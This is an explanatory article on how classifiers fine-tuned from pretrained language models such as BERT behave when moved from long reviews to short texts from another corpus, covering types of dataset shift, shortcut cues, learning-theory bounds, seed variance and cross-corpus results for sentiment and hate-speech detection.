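# How text classifiers built on pretrained language models behave on short texts from another corpus

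## What a fine-tuned classifier is, and how two corpora can differ

A text classifier is a program that assigns each text to one of a fixed set of classes, such as spam or legitimate mail, toxic or harmless comment, or favourable or unfavourable review. Since about 2018, developers have usually built such programs in two stages. They take a language model that has already learned the general patterns of a language from a very large body of unlabelled text (pretraining), and they train it further on examples of one task labelled with the correct class (fine-tuning). The labelled examples come from a collection called the source corpus. Developers hold back part of this corpus and use it to test the finished classifier, which is called an in-domain test. The texts that people then want to classify often come from a different collection, the target corpus, which has its own writers, subjects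 and typical text length.

A sentiment classifier separates favourable from unfavourable opinions. Its developers might train it on film reviews of several hundred words, and a streaming site might then run it on the one-line comments viewers leave under each film.

### From text to score

A tokenizer first splits the comment "Not the worst way to spend an evening" into tokens, keeping common words whole and breaking rarer ones into pieces. The model described in *BERT* (2018), the template for most fine-tuned classifiers since, has a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens and places a special classification token at the start of every text. Each token becomes a vector, a list of numbers, and the encoder passes these vectors through a stack of layers, twelve in the smaller version of BERT. In every layer, each token's vector takes in information from all the others, to its left and its right, so "worst"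 after "not the" ends up with a different vector from "worst" alone. After the last layer, the classifier keeps only the classification token's vector and bases its decision on the 768 numbers in it.

Designs vary at this step. Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, average the vectors of all the tokens instead, and *MaxPoolBERT* (2025) tests ways of using several layers and tokens at once. Either way, a six-word comment and a five-hundred-word review become vectors of the same size, and the same classification layer handles both. Under averaging, a single token has about a sixth of the weight in the comment and less than a five-hundredth in the review, although each token's vector already contains some information about its neighbours.

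The classification layer is simple arithmetic. It holds one row of weights per class, multiplies each row with the text's vector h, adds a constant, and so obtains one number per class, z₀ for unfavourable and z₁ for favourable. The softmax function turns the pair into a score between 0 and 1:

s(x) = exp(z₁) / (exp(z₀) + exp(z₁))

Pretraining supplies nearly all of this machinery. BERT's developers hid 15% of the tokens in each passage and trained the model to guess them from the rest, using 800 million words of books and 2,500 million words of Wikipedia. They also trained it to tell whether one passage followed another. Fine-tuning for two classes adds only 2 × 768 = 1,536 weights plus the constants, but it also adjusts all 110 million existing ones. *BERT* notes that before fine-tuning, the vector at the classification token is not a meaningful representation of the sentence. So although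 the model may well have seen every word of a one-line comment during pretraining, it learns from the reviews alone which of its knowledge bears on "favourable". Newer encoders also learn the classification task through fine-tuning. The ModernBERT models of Warner, Chaffin and colleagues (2024), in *Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer*, learned from 2 trillion tokens and read up to 8,192 tokens at a time, against 512 for BERT, but users still fine-tune them on a particular labelled corpus.

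A large language model can do the same job without fine-tuning. The user writes a prompt that names the classes, perhaps adds a few labelled examples ("few-shot" prompting, as opposed to "zero-shot"), appends the text, and reads the class from the model's reply. The prompt, rather than thousands of labelled reviews, defines the classes. The user usually loses the class scores, however. Valdes Gonzalez (2026) points out in *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* that a fine-tuned encoder exposes these scores, while commercial interfaces to large models typically return only a label or a likelihood figure that users cannot compare across providers.

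Valdes Gonzalez tested both methods on IMDB, which contains long film reviews, and SST-2, which contains short phrases about films, and scored them by macro-F1, which accounts for both missed texts and false alarms and weights each class equally.

| Classifier | IMDB (long reviews) | SST-2 (short phrases) |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, fine-tuned on each corpus separately | 93.4 | 94.4 |
| GPT-4o, zero-shot | 96.1 | 87.0 |
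| Claude Sonnet 4.5, zero-shot | 96.5 | 91.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, few-shot | 96.5 | 94.4 |

Newer models have since replaced both prompted models, so the comparison between methods is dated. The BERT row is still useful because it shows that the encoder handled short texts well when it had trained on short texts. A random split of phrases can put fragments of one sentence in both the training and test sets, which can inflate the encoder's accuracy, but *BERT* reports a similar accuracy, 93.5%, for a model of the same size on the benchmark's official test. All of these tests are in-domain, though, and the comparison does not include results on the phrases for the encoder trained on the reviews.

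### Ranking and threshold

To turn the score into a decision, someone has to set a threshold, usually 0.5. Texts that score above it are assigned to the positive class, which is the class the classifier is meant to detect (here, the favourable one). *LxCIM* (2025), a paper on measuring two-class classifiers, explains that 0.5 is the right threshold when the score is a calibrated probability, so that 70% of the texts scoring 0.7 are positive, and when false alarms and misses are equally serious. According to a result cited in *Resolving power* (2023), any other threshold implies a judgement about how serious one error is relative to the other, because it trades false alarms against misses at a particular rate.

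At a given threshold, the true-positive rate is the share of positive texts that the classifier flags as positive, and the false-positive rate is the share of negative texts that it flags as positive. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on the threshold. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen positive text scores above a randomly chosen negative one. A classifier that guesses has an AUROC of 0.5, and one that ranks every positive text above every negative text has an AUROC of 1.

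A classifier can rank perfectly and still decide badly. Suppose the review-trained classifier gives six comments the following scores (comments and numbers are invented).

| Comment | True class | Score | Decision at 0.5 | Decision at 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Loved every minute" | favourable | 0.97 | favourable | favourable |
| "Best film I've seen this year" | favourable | 0.93 | favourable | favourable |
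| "worth it for the ending" | favourable | 0.90 | favourable | favourable |
| "I want my two hours back" | unfavourable | 0.81 | **favourable** | unfavourable |
| "not for me" | unfavourable | 0.64 | **favourable** | unfavourable |
| "Awful" | unfavourable | 0.31 | unfavourable | unfavourable |

The favourable comment has the higher score in all nine pairings of a favourable comment with an unfavourable one, so the AUROC is 1. At the threshold of 0.5, the true-positive rate is 3 out of 3, but the false-positive rate is 2 out of 3. Any threshold between 0.81 and 0.90 would classify all six comments correctly, but that range can't be determined from the reviews. Finding it requires knowing the true class of some comments. If the scores were in the same order but all below 0.5, the AUROC would still be 1, and the classifier would miss every favourable comment.

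### Three ways in which corpora differ

Let x be a text and y its label. P(x) is how common text x is in a corpus, P(y) is the share of texts with label y, and P(y|x) is the probability that text x has label y. P(x) and P(y|x) together describe the corpus completely, because their product is the probability of text x appearing with label y. That probability also equals P(y)·P(x|y), where P(x|y) is how common text x is within class y. Statisticians classify differences between corpora by which of these terms change and which stay the same.

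Under input shift, the distribution of texts, P(x), changes, but the probability of each label given a text, P(y|x), does not. For example, six-word comments might replace four-hundred-word reviews, while any given text would still deserve the same label. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (González, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2023) gives the real example of Twitter raising its limit from 140 to 280 characters in 2017. Longer tweets became more common, but length itself did not make opinions more or less favourable. The rule that the classifier should have learned still holds under input shift, but the classifier only approximates it, and González and colleagues note that the approximation can be poor where training texts were sparse. A corpus of long reviews contains very few one-line texts, so a classifier trained on it may label them poorly.

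Class-balance shift changes P(y) but not P(x|y). Favourable comments read the same as before, but there are more or fewer of them. Class balance differs a good deal between real corpora. In the Amazon reviews that González and colleagues used, 58% of book reviews gave five stars and 9% gave one, compared with 46% and 19% of electronics reviews. If three-star reviews are left out, as in most of their experiments, and four or five stars count as favourable, about 82% of book reviews and 70% of electronics reviews are favourable.

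At a fixed threshold, a pure class-balance shift does not change the true-positive and false-positive rates, because each is computed within one class. It does change how likely a decision is to be correct. Suppose the two rates are 90% and 10%. Among 1,000 texts of which half are favourable, the classifier flags 450 correctly and 50 wrongly. If only a tenth are favourable, it flags 90 correctly and 90 wrongly, so only half of its flags are correct. The scores become miscalibrated for the same reason. *Shift Happens* (2021) corrects them by multiplying each class's old probability by P_new(y)/P_old(y), then rescaling the results to add up to 1. A calibrated 0.7 from a balanced corpus becomes 0.14/(0.14 + 0.54), or about 0.21, when only a tenth of the texts are favourable.

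P(y|x) therefore also changes when the class balance shifts, even though no word has changed its meaning. It changes most for ambiguous texts. "Loved every minute" is favourable whatever the class balance, but the probability that "well, that was something" is favourable depends heavily on the share of favourable texts in the corpus.

Labelling shift means that the same text would get a different label in the other corpus. In its pure form, P(y|x) changes while P(x) stays fixed. González and colleagues produce it by changing the number of stars a review needs to count as favourable, so that some reviews switch class although their text stays the same. Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022), in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, give the example of "it doesn't run", which is a complaint about software but praise for mascara. The streaming site may face a more ordinary version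 of the problem. Reviews usually come with the reviewer's own star rating, while short posts must be labelled by hand, as *Cross-domain Sentiment Classification in Spanish* (2023) observes of tweets. An annotator who sees only "Well, I finished it" may label it neutral or even mildly favourable, although the writer meant two stars.

A better classifier cannot fix labelling shift. Hupkes and colleagues remark that if the same text has contradictory labels in the two corpora, it is unclear what the right answer at test time would be. One solution is to add the missing context to the input, for instance a line in the prompt saying that the text is about mascara. The two inputs then differ, so their labels no longer contradict each other.

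Researchers name these shifts inconsistently. They nearly always call input shift "covariate shift", but they call class-balance shift "prior probability shift", "prior shift", "target shift" or "label shift", among other names that González and colleagues collect. Hupkes and colleagues use "label shift" for a change in P(y|x), which most other authors call "concept shift", so readers have to check a paper's formula to see which meaning of "label shift" it uses.

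### What "domain" bundles together

Real corpora seldom differ in only one of these respects. Researchers usually describe a move between corpora as a change of domain, though Hupkes and colleagues concede that "domain" has no precise definition. *What to do about non-standard (or non-canonical) language in NLP* (2016) calls the term overloaded and says it covers, among other things, topic, genre, style, medium, the purpose of the communication and the writers' demographics. According to *Can Humans Identify Domains?* (2024), topic and the cluster of genre, medium and style have the largest effects in practice.

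Moving from reviews to comments changes most items on that list at once. Comments are shorter, appear on a different platform, use more slang and loose spelling, address other viewers instead of advising strangers, and focus on one actor or scene rather than the whole film. Their labels probably come from annotators rather than from the writers' own star ratings. Published comparisons also combine several differences. *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2023) cites the poor transfer between SST, the parent corpus of SST-2, and IMDB, and describes the contrast as one between experts' texts and long reviews by laypeople. Because the two corpora differ in both length and expertise, the comparison alone cannot separate the effects of each.

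Some websites come closer to isolating length. *Text Length Adaptation in Sentiment Classification* (2019) describes Naver Movies and Douban Movies, two large East Asian review sites that each have one channel for short reviews and another for long ones. Subject and platform are the same in both channels, but reviewers choose which channel to use. People with a grievance may choose differently from fans, and then the class balance changes along with the length. A fall in performance between two corpora therefore reflects all the differences between them, whether it is measured against the classifier's own score on its source corpus (the source drop) or against a classifier trained on the target corpus (the target drop).

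### Cues and shortcuts

A cue is any property of a text that affects the classifier's decision. Cues include words and potentially length, punctuation, spelling or the mention of a particular name. A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the source corpus but isn't part of what the label means. Li and colleagues call shortcuts biased features. Yang, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Text Classification*, illustrate the difference with the sentence "Jonny's movies are great". The word "great" makes the sentence favourable. If the training reviews happen to praise Jonny often, "Jonny" also becomes a cue, and the classifier may then get "Cathy's movies are great" wrong.

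Grunenwald and colleagues distinguish three ways in which shortcuts arise, and each could occur in a corpus of film reviews:

- The label itself leaves a mark on the text, as when a site adds "Recommended" to every review with four stars or more.
- A common cause lies behind both label and wording. Devotees of a series rate its films highly and also use the characters' nicknames, so the nicknames come to predict praise.
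- The corpus was selected in a way that ties the two together. An editor who keeps only detailed praise but lets curt complaints through produces a corpus in which short means unfavourable.

Yang and colleagues cite a real example of length as a shortcut in natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Annotators had written the second sentence of each pair to order. About half of the second sentences with fewer than five tokens followed from the first, and about half of those with more than twelve neither followed from it nor contradicted it, so a model could beat chance by counting words. A sentiment classifier trained on the editor's corpus would lean towards "unfavourable" for a one-line comment almost whatever it said. If the short reviews had come mostly from fans, it would lean towards "favourable". Either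 classifier would score higher on the in-domain test by using this shortcut, because the held-out reviews follow the same pattern as the training reviews.

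## Theory: why a good score on one corpus does not fix behaviour on another

Getting from a classifier's in-domain error rate to its error rate on another corpus takes further assumptions, and a theorem from learning theory sets them out. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved that for any classifier h, source corpus S and target corpus T,

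ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

where ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) are the shares of source and target texts that h labels wrongly, d(S, T) is a distance between the two corpora, and λ is the combined error of the best single classifier for both. The in-domain test estimates only ε_S(h).

### What the bound contains

The distance depends on H, the set of all classifiers that training could produce, such as those given by every possible setting of an encoder's weights. Any two classifiers in H disagree on some fraction of source texts and some fraction of target texts. Half of d(S, T) is the largest gap between these two fractions across all pairs in H. If some pair agrees on every source text and disagrees on every target text, half the distance is 1, its maximum. Calculating the distance requires no labels because it depends only on whether classifiers agree, not on whether they are right.

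λ is the smallest sum of source and target error that any classifier in H achieves, and h* is the classifier that achieves it. In the proof, h can be wrong on the target only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. They disagree on the target at most ½ d(S, T) more often than on the source, and on the source they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. The error of h on the target is therefore at most ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + ε_S(h*) + ε_T(h*), where the last two terms add up to λ.

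Labelling shift enters the bound through λ. Suppose that two corpora contain the same texts, but the target's annotators use a stricter definition of "favourable" and reverse the label of one text in ten. Every classifier is wrong about each of those texts in one corpus or the other, so λ is at least 0.10. λ can also be large without labelling shift, if no classifier in H can handle both corpora. Ben-David and colleagues also give a simpler bound with a separate term for the difference between the two labelling rules. They replaced it because it relies on a distance that nobody can estimate accurately from a finite sample.

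For product reviews, they expect λ to be small because a classifier that gives positive weight to words of praise and negative weight to words of criticism should do reasonably well on any product. Checking this requires labelled target texts, and they point out that someone with enough of those would not need to transfer a classifier.

### Why it rarely predicts a score

The distance is a worst case over all pairs in H, including pairs that no sensible training run would return. One can estimate it from below by training a classifier to tell source texts from target texts. If that classifier mistakes a share e of each corpus for the other, half the distance is at least 1 − 2e. Word count alone is nearly enough to tell long film reviews from one-line comments. If e is 1%, half the distance is at least 0.98, and the bound permits almost any error rate on the comments. Adding the same footer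 to every comment would raise the distance just as much, even if it never affected a sentiment decision.

The full theorem also adds an allowance for estimating the distance from a sample:

4 √((2k log 2m + log(2/δ)) / m)

Here m is the number of unlabelled texts from each corpus, δ is the accepted risk that the bound fails, and k is the VC dimension, the largest number of texts that the classifiers in H can label in every possible way. Ben-David and colleagues tried their theory on Amazon reviews with a linear model of 1,600 words and word pairs, for which k is 1,601. With 6,000 texts per product type and δ at 5%, the allowance alone is about 9, while an error rate cannot exceed 1. They left the allowance out of their plots and warned that the plotted values still could not replace the true error, because with book or DVD reviews as the source, the distance alone was well above ½, the error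 rate of a coin toss.

The plots did have roughly the right shape, with more distant product types making worse sources for classifying clothing reviews. The distance may therefore help in choosing between sources even when it cannot predict an error rate. The theory also implies a limit to what a large source corpus can achieve, because adding source reviews can reduce ε_S(h) but not the distance between the reviews and the comments. In an illustration with values close to those of the Amazon data, once about 3,130 labelled target texts are available, the bound is lowest when training ignores the source corpus.

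The error may be low even when its upper bound is high. A classifier can transfer well between two distant corpora if it happens to have learned the right rule, but the in-domain score does not show whether it has.

### Two rules with the same score

A hypothetical source corpus contains 1,000 film reviews, in which every favourable review is short and every unfavourable one is long. One classifier has learned to judge reviews by meaning and another by length alone. The target corpus has the reverse pattern, with one-line reviews from people who hated the film and long reviews from fans.

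| Kind of text | Source texts | Target texts | Judging by meaning | Judging by length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, favourable | 500 | 0 | favourable | favourable |
| Long, unfavourable | 500 | 0 | unfavourable | unfavourable |
| Short, unfavourable | 0 | 500 | unfavourable | **favourable** |
| Long, favourable | 0 | 500 | favourable | **unfavourable** |

Both classifiers score 100% on the source. On the target, the classifier that judges by meaning still scores 100%, but the one that judges by length scores 0%. A bigger in-domain test would not separate them, and neither would more training reviews of the same two kinds. The source error is 0, and λ is 0 because judging by meaning works on both corpora, but half the distance is 1. The bound on target error is therefore 100%, which the classifier that judges by length reaches. If the target contained only short comments, half of them favourable,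 that classifier would label every comment favourable and score 50%.

Most classifiers would use both cues. Let m be +1 for favourable meaning and −1 for unfavourable, let l be +1 for a short text and −1 for a long one, and let the score be a·m + b·l, with a positive score meaning "favourable". In the source corpus m and l are always equal, so the score is (a + b)·m, and every classifier with a positive a + b is perfect. In the target corpus l is the opposite of m, so the score is (a − b)·m, and the classifier gets every text right if a > b and every text wrong if a < b.

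Ordinary training never determines that. Gradient descent, the standard method, adjusts each weight in proportion to its effect on the training error. Because m and l are equal in every source text, a and b always receive the same adjustment, and a − b keeps its starting value. If a starts at 0.1 and b at 0.3, and training adds 2 to each, the classifier gives every source text the right label with 99% probability and every target text the wrong label with 55% probability. If the two starting values are swapped, it labels every target text correctly.

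D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it could return many classifiers that do equally well on held-out source data. In one of their examples, from epidemiology, early case counts show only how fast an infection grows, which is the transmission rate minus 1/(number of infectious days). A rate of 0.7 with two infectious days and a rate of 0.3 with ten both give growth of 0.2 a day. Models that fit the early counts equally well can still forecast peaks that differ by orders of magnitude.

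"Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning" distinguishes underspecification from structural failure. In structural failure, a shortcut improves the in-domain score, so the best classifier for the source corpus has to use it. For instance, if length helped classify reviews with ambiguous wording, every well-trained classifier would use it. Structural failure should therefore recur each time the model is retrained. With underspecification, retraining can produce a classifier that scores the same on the source but behaves quite differently on the target.

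### Retraining with another random seed

A random seed is the number that starts a computer's random-number generator. In fine-tuning, it determines the initial weights of the classification layer and the order of the training texts. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned the same pretrained BERT 100 times on MNLI, a large corpus for natural language inference, changing only these two things between runs.

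They then tested all 100 classifiers on HANS, a set of sentence pairs built to expose shortcuts such as word overlap. In MNLI, a second sentence that reuses the words of the first usually follows from it. HANS contains pairs where it does not, such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor". Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Test | Lowest of 100 runs | Highest | Mean |
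|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, in-domain | 83.6% | 84.8% | 84% |
| HANS, overlap gives the right answer | 93% | 98% | 96% |
| HANS, subject and object swapped | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| HANS, misleading prepositional phrase | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| HANS, misleading passive | 0% | 4% | 1% |

In-domain, the runs behaved much alike, and any two agreed on 93.1% of the MNLI examples on average. They differed on sentences with swapped subjects and objects, where some had learned to use word order and others had not. But the seed was not the only influence, because training usually favoured the overlap shortcut. Mean accuracy on the swapped sentences was 19%, far below chance, and all 100 runs failed on passives. HANS consists of template sentences chosen to defeat particular shortcuts, so runs may diverge less on a natural target corpus, where the shortcut often still gives the right answer.

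McCoy and colleagues suspected that the training error has many minima, all equally good on the source, and that chance determines which one a run reaches. Later work on the same 100 classifiers supports this. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that Juneja and colleagues found the runs that succeeded on HANS and the runs that relied on overlap in separate basins, which are regions of low error with higher error between them.

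The 100 runs had all started from one pretrained model, and McCoy and colleagues guessed that repeating the pretraining as well would widen the spread. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained the larger version of BERT five times and fine-tuned each copy 20 times. MNLI accuracy stayed between 83.4% and 84.4%, but accuracy on most of the stress tests varied far more. This stress-test accuracy depended on both the pretraining seed and the fine-tuning seed. Picking the run with the best in-domain score would not have improved it much. The rank correlation between MNLI and HANS accuracy was 0.07, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. The correlation with MNLI accuracy was about 0.4 for stress tests with misspelled words. For a stress test of mismatched sentence lengths, it was 0.33 on one version and −0.03 on the other. The stress tests also mostly correlated weakly with one another,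 so a run that did not rely on one shortcut could still rely on another.

Even on texts from the training corpus, classifiers that differ only in their random seed can disagree. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a successor to BERT, with five seeds per task. On SST-2, the short film phrases, pairs of runs gave the same label to 98.1% of the texts. On one small inference task they agreed on 72%, but accuracy varied so widely that some runs had probably failed to train properly.

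Some of the measured difference between seeds also comes from the particular examples in the test set. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) reports 1,000 fine-tunings each of BERT-base and BERT-large on a paraphrase task. For BERT-base, the standard deviation of the error rate between runs was 0.80 percentage points, but it would be an estimated 0.21 points on an unlimited test set. For BERT-large the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so those runs did differ in quality. The ranges on HANS are much too wide for this noise to explain.

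### Seeds in newer models

BERT is old by now, and comparable tests on current large models are scarce. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), which used three random seeds, attributes this to the expense of fine-tuning large models, which means researchers seldom repeat it with several seeds.

The most thorough recent experiment used very small models. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) pretrained 278 six-layer transformers that differed only in their random seeds. The pretraining data were strings of characters stating geometric facts about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. They then fine-tuned each model to compute angles from sets of four cities that were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere, and tested it on sets of four that mixed the two regions.

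Pretraining error varied by no more than 5% between models. Accuracy on the mixed sets ranged from 0.07 to 0.50, and only 15 of the 278 models reached 0.30. Most models, including many that failed on the mixed sets, did well on new examples of the kind they had trained on, with a median accuracy of 0.89. Changing the fine-tuning seed generally made much less difference than changing the pretraining seed, which supports McCoy and colleagues' guess.

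Yang and Park traced the difference to how the models represent the cities internally. Training two poor models to copy a good model's internal vectors raised their accuracy on mixed sets to 0.28 and 0.27. Training them to copy the good model's predictions left it at 0.07, even though their predictions moved closer to the good model's. Yang and Park also reproduced the benefit of copying vectors in two small language models, Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. City angles are very different from sentiment, so the size of the effect can't be assumed to hold for text classifiers. But the basic pattern from 2019, in which models score similarly on familiar data and very differently elsewhere, has reappeared in a different architecture and a different task.

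### How fine-tuning can damage what pretraining learned

In Yang and Park's experiment, the models whose weights changed least during fine-tuning tended to generalize best. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) had earlier shown one way such changes can do harm. It compared ordinary fine-tuning with linear probing, which trains only the classification layer and leaves the pretrained model unchanged.

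Their argument works in a model small enough to solve by hand. Suppose the strength of praise in a text is x₁ + x₂, where x₁ is praise in full sentences and x₂ is praise in slang. The pretrained model already computes the feature b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ with b₁ = b₂ = 1, so the feature equals the strength of praise. A final weight v multiplies this feature and starts at 0. The training reviews contain no slang, so x₂ is 0 in all of them.

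- Linear probing adjusts only v. It ends at v = 1, and the output is x₁ + x₂, correct for reviews and for slang.
- Fine-tuning adjusts v and b₁ together until their product is 1. Very small gradient steps keep v² − b₁² constant, which leads to v ≈ 0.79 and b₁ ≈ 1.27. Nothing in the reviews affects b₂, which stays at 1. The output is x₁ + 0.79x₂.

Both versions are perfect on the reviews, but the fine-tuned one scores slang praise about a fifth too low. The pretrained feature gave both kinds of praise equal weight, and fine-tuning increased its weight only in the direction in which the reviews vary. Kumar and colleagues prove a general version for two-layer linear networks. If the pretrained features are good and the target data vary in directions absent from the training data, fine-tuning does worse on the target than linear probing throughout training.

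They then tested the prediction on image classifiers, averaging over six source datasets and ten shifted targets.

| Training method | Source accuracy | Target accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning all weights | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Linear probing | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Linear probing, then fine-tuning | 85.7% | 68.9% |

Starting fine-tuning from a trained classification layer gave the best averages on both source and target data, as the theory suggests, because v then needs to change little and so changes the features less. Fine-tuning still beat linear probing on the two targets that closely resembled their source, and it can also do better when the pretrained features are poor. In one dataset, features moved by an average of 0.0188 for source images and 0.0167 for target images. The theory predicts more movement for source images, but this difference is much smaller than in the two-variable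 example, where the slang weight does not move at all.

All of this evidence comes from images. For text, Grunenwald and colleagues froze the encoder and trained only a classification layer, so fine-tuning could not distort the pretrained features. Their classifiers still learned planted shortcuts. When the shortcut pointed to the wrong label at test time, a training method that penalizes cues whose predictive value varies between training sources beat ordinary training by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points, but it scored 2.2 to 11.7 points lower in-domain. Freezing the encoder may therefore preserve good features, but it does not stop the classification layer from relying on bad ones.

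In Yang and Park's experiments, ordinary fine-tuning brought most models to a similar in-domain accuracy, which hid much of the difference between them. When the researchers slowed the change in the models' internal vectors during fine-tuning, models with poor representations could no longer fit even the training task well. In-domain accuracy then ranged from 0.10 to 0.86, and its correlation with accuracy on the mixed sets rose from 0.51 to 0.67.

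### Why short texts are exposed

Suppose a classifier adds up evidence sentence by sentence. It starts from a constant of +1.0 and subtracts 0.4 for every critical sentence, and the probability of "positive" is 1/(1 + e^−score). A review with ten critical sentences scores 1.0 − 4.0 = −3.0, which gives a probability of 5%. A comment with one critical sentence and nothing else scores +0.6, which gives 65%. The comment is as critical as the review, sentence for sentence, but it contains too little evidence to outweigh the constant. Two critical sentences still give 55%, and the probability falls below half only at three.

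A source corpus of long reviews constrains that constant only weakly. Classifier A is the one above, which adds 0.2 for each favourable sentence. Classifier B starts from −1.0, subtracts 0.2 for each critical sentence and adds 0.4 for each favourable one.

| Text | Probability of "positive", A | Probability of "positive", B |
|---|---|---|
| Ten critical sentences | 5% | 5% |
| Ten favourable sentences | 95% | 95% |
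| One critical sentence | **65%** | 23% |
| One favourable sentence | 77% | **35%** |

On ten-sentence reviews that are entirely favourable or entirely critical, A and B give identical probabilities. On single sentences, A always predicts positive and B always predicts negative. Someone who knew only the review scores could not tell which kind of error to expect. Adding five-sentence reviews to the in-domain test would not expose the problem, because both classifiers also label those correctly, although with different probabilities.

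Both classifiers still rank the two single sentences correctly, and a threshold of 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B would correct their decisions. The error rate at a fixed threshold can therefore change with text length even when the ranking is perfect.

The example shows how length can matter, but it does not prove that it does in a real encoder, which is more complex than a plain sum. An encoder can learn to adjust for length. If it averages token vectors, ten similar sentences produce roughly the same average as one, so the constant has no more influence in a short text than in a long one. But if the cues in different sentences vary independently, the average over one sentence varies about three times as much as the average over ten. A popular actor's name that would have little effect in a long review can then determine the label of a six-word comment.

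## Comparisons across corpora: how much performance is lost

Researchers measure a classifier's error on a target corpus because theory does not determine it. They train the classifier on one corpus, test it on others, and compare those scores with in-domain scores. The reported results range from almost no loss to nearly complete failure.

### Early benchmarks

Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, compared BERT and its relatives with older models such as bag-of-words, which ignores word order. Using seven datasets for sentiment, sentence similarity, reading comprehension and inference, they trained models on texts from one source and tested them on texts from another. For sentiment, this could mean training on reviews of one kind of restaurant and testing on reviews of another, or moving between IMDB's long reviews and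 SST-2's short phrases. The pretrained models lost much less performance than the older ones. Larger pretrained models were not reliably more robust than smaller ones, but more varied pretraining text seemed to help.

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023) argued in *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP* that such tests had been too easy. Their benchmark, BOSS, contains 20 datasets for five tasks: sentiment, toxicity, inference, finding names in text, and answering questions from a passage. Each task has one source corpus and three target corpora. For toxicity, the source is Civil Comments, a large collection of online comments, and the targets are deliberately altered comments, implicit hate speech and machine-generated statements about minorities. Because Yuan and colleagues chose large, varied sources and then looked for targets that differed from them in meaning and caused a marked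 drop in performance, the drops in BOSS are those of hard cases rather than typical ones.

Five established methods for making models more robust rarely did much better than ordinary fine-tuning. Classifiers that did better on the source usually did better on the targets too. Yuan and colleagues also tested five large language models. Small fine-tuned models were clearly better on the source, while large models prompted with a few examples tended to be better on the targets.

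Whether fine-tuning a large model harms its performance on other corpora seems to depend on the kind of output. In *Unveiling the Generalization Power of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama-2 on 2,000 to 6,000 examples from one dataset, then tested it on other datasets for the same task. They compared the fine-tuned models with the unmodified Llama-2, prompted with and without worked examples. On paraphrase detection and inference, the fine-tuned models beat the unmodified one on all four unfamiliar datasets. Classifiers trained on Amazon reviews roughly matched the unmodified model on SST-2 and on Yelp reviews. Models fine-tuned to write summaries or questions did worse than the unmodified model on unfamiliar datasets.

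According to the researchers, this is because a classifier chooses from the same few labels on every corpus, whereas a good summary of a news story may look different from a good summary of a scientific review. The scoring also helped the classifiers, because it used only the probabilities of the permitted labels. The classifiers were compared with the unmodified model, so these results show that fine-tuning did not make them worse on the new corpora, but they could still have scored far lower there than on the corpora they were fine-tuned on.

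### Abusive language: the same task in many corpora

Abusive-language detection is the best-studied case, partly because researchers have published dozens of labelled corpora that supposedly cover much the same thing. Some legal definitions of abusive language focus on incitement to violence, while other definitions include insults and slurs.

In *xList-Hate*, Girón, Miralles and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned encoders and large language models on three English corpora and tested each model on all three. Measuring Hate Speech contains comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit, HateXplain contains posts from Twitter and Gab, and Stormfront contains posts from a white supremacist forum. The table gives AUROC for BERT first, then for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, with in-domain scores in bold.

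| Trained on | Tested on Measuring Hate Speech | Tested on HateXplain | Tested on Stormfront |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring Hate Speech | **0.869 / 0.913** | 0.707 / 0.844 | 0.797 / 0.914 |
| HateXplain | 0.666 / 0.823 | **0.866 / 0.915** | 0.777 / 0.831 |
| Stormfront | 0.601 / 0.785 | 0.663 / 0.835 | **0.845 / 0.950** |

BERT's source drop ranges from 0.07 to 0.24. Its lowest AUROC, 0.601, is not far above the 0.5 expected from random guessing. Changing the classification threshold cannot fix these losses, because the model ranks the texts poorly.

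Gemma usually lost less performance than BERT on other corpora. When both were trained on Measuring Hate Speech, Gemma led BERT by only 0.044 on that corpus but by 0.137 and 0.117 on the other two. Large models did not always transfer better, however. After training on HateXplain, Mistral 24B scored slightly higher in-domain than Gemma (0.924 against 0.915), but it averaged 0.658 on four other test sets, below both Gemma (0.864) and BERT (0.688). Choosing between the two large models by in-domain score would therefore have favoured Mistral, despite its worse transfer.

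The measured loss in the table also depends on the choice of baseline. Gemma trained on Measuring Hate Speech scored 0.913 on that corpus and 0.914 on Stormfront, so its source drop is practically zero. But Gemma trained on Stormfront scored 0.950 on the same Stormfront posts, so the target drop is 0.036. The source drop doesn't reflect this loss because Stormfront was the easier test for this model.

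### Transfer in one direction and back

BERT transferred much better from Measuring Hate Speech to Stormfront (0.797) than from Stormfront to Measuring Hate Speech (0.601). The difficulty of the two tests does not explain this, because compared with a BERT trained on the target corpus, the transferred model lost 0.048 on Stormfront and 0.268 on Measuring Hate Speech.
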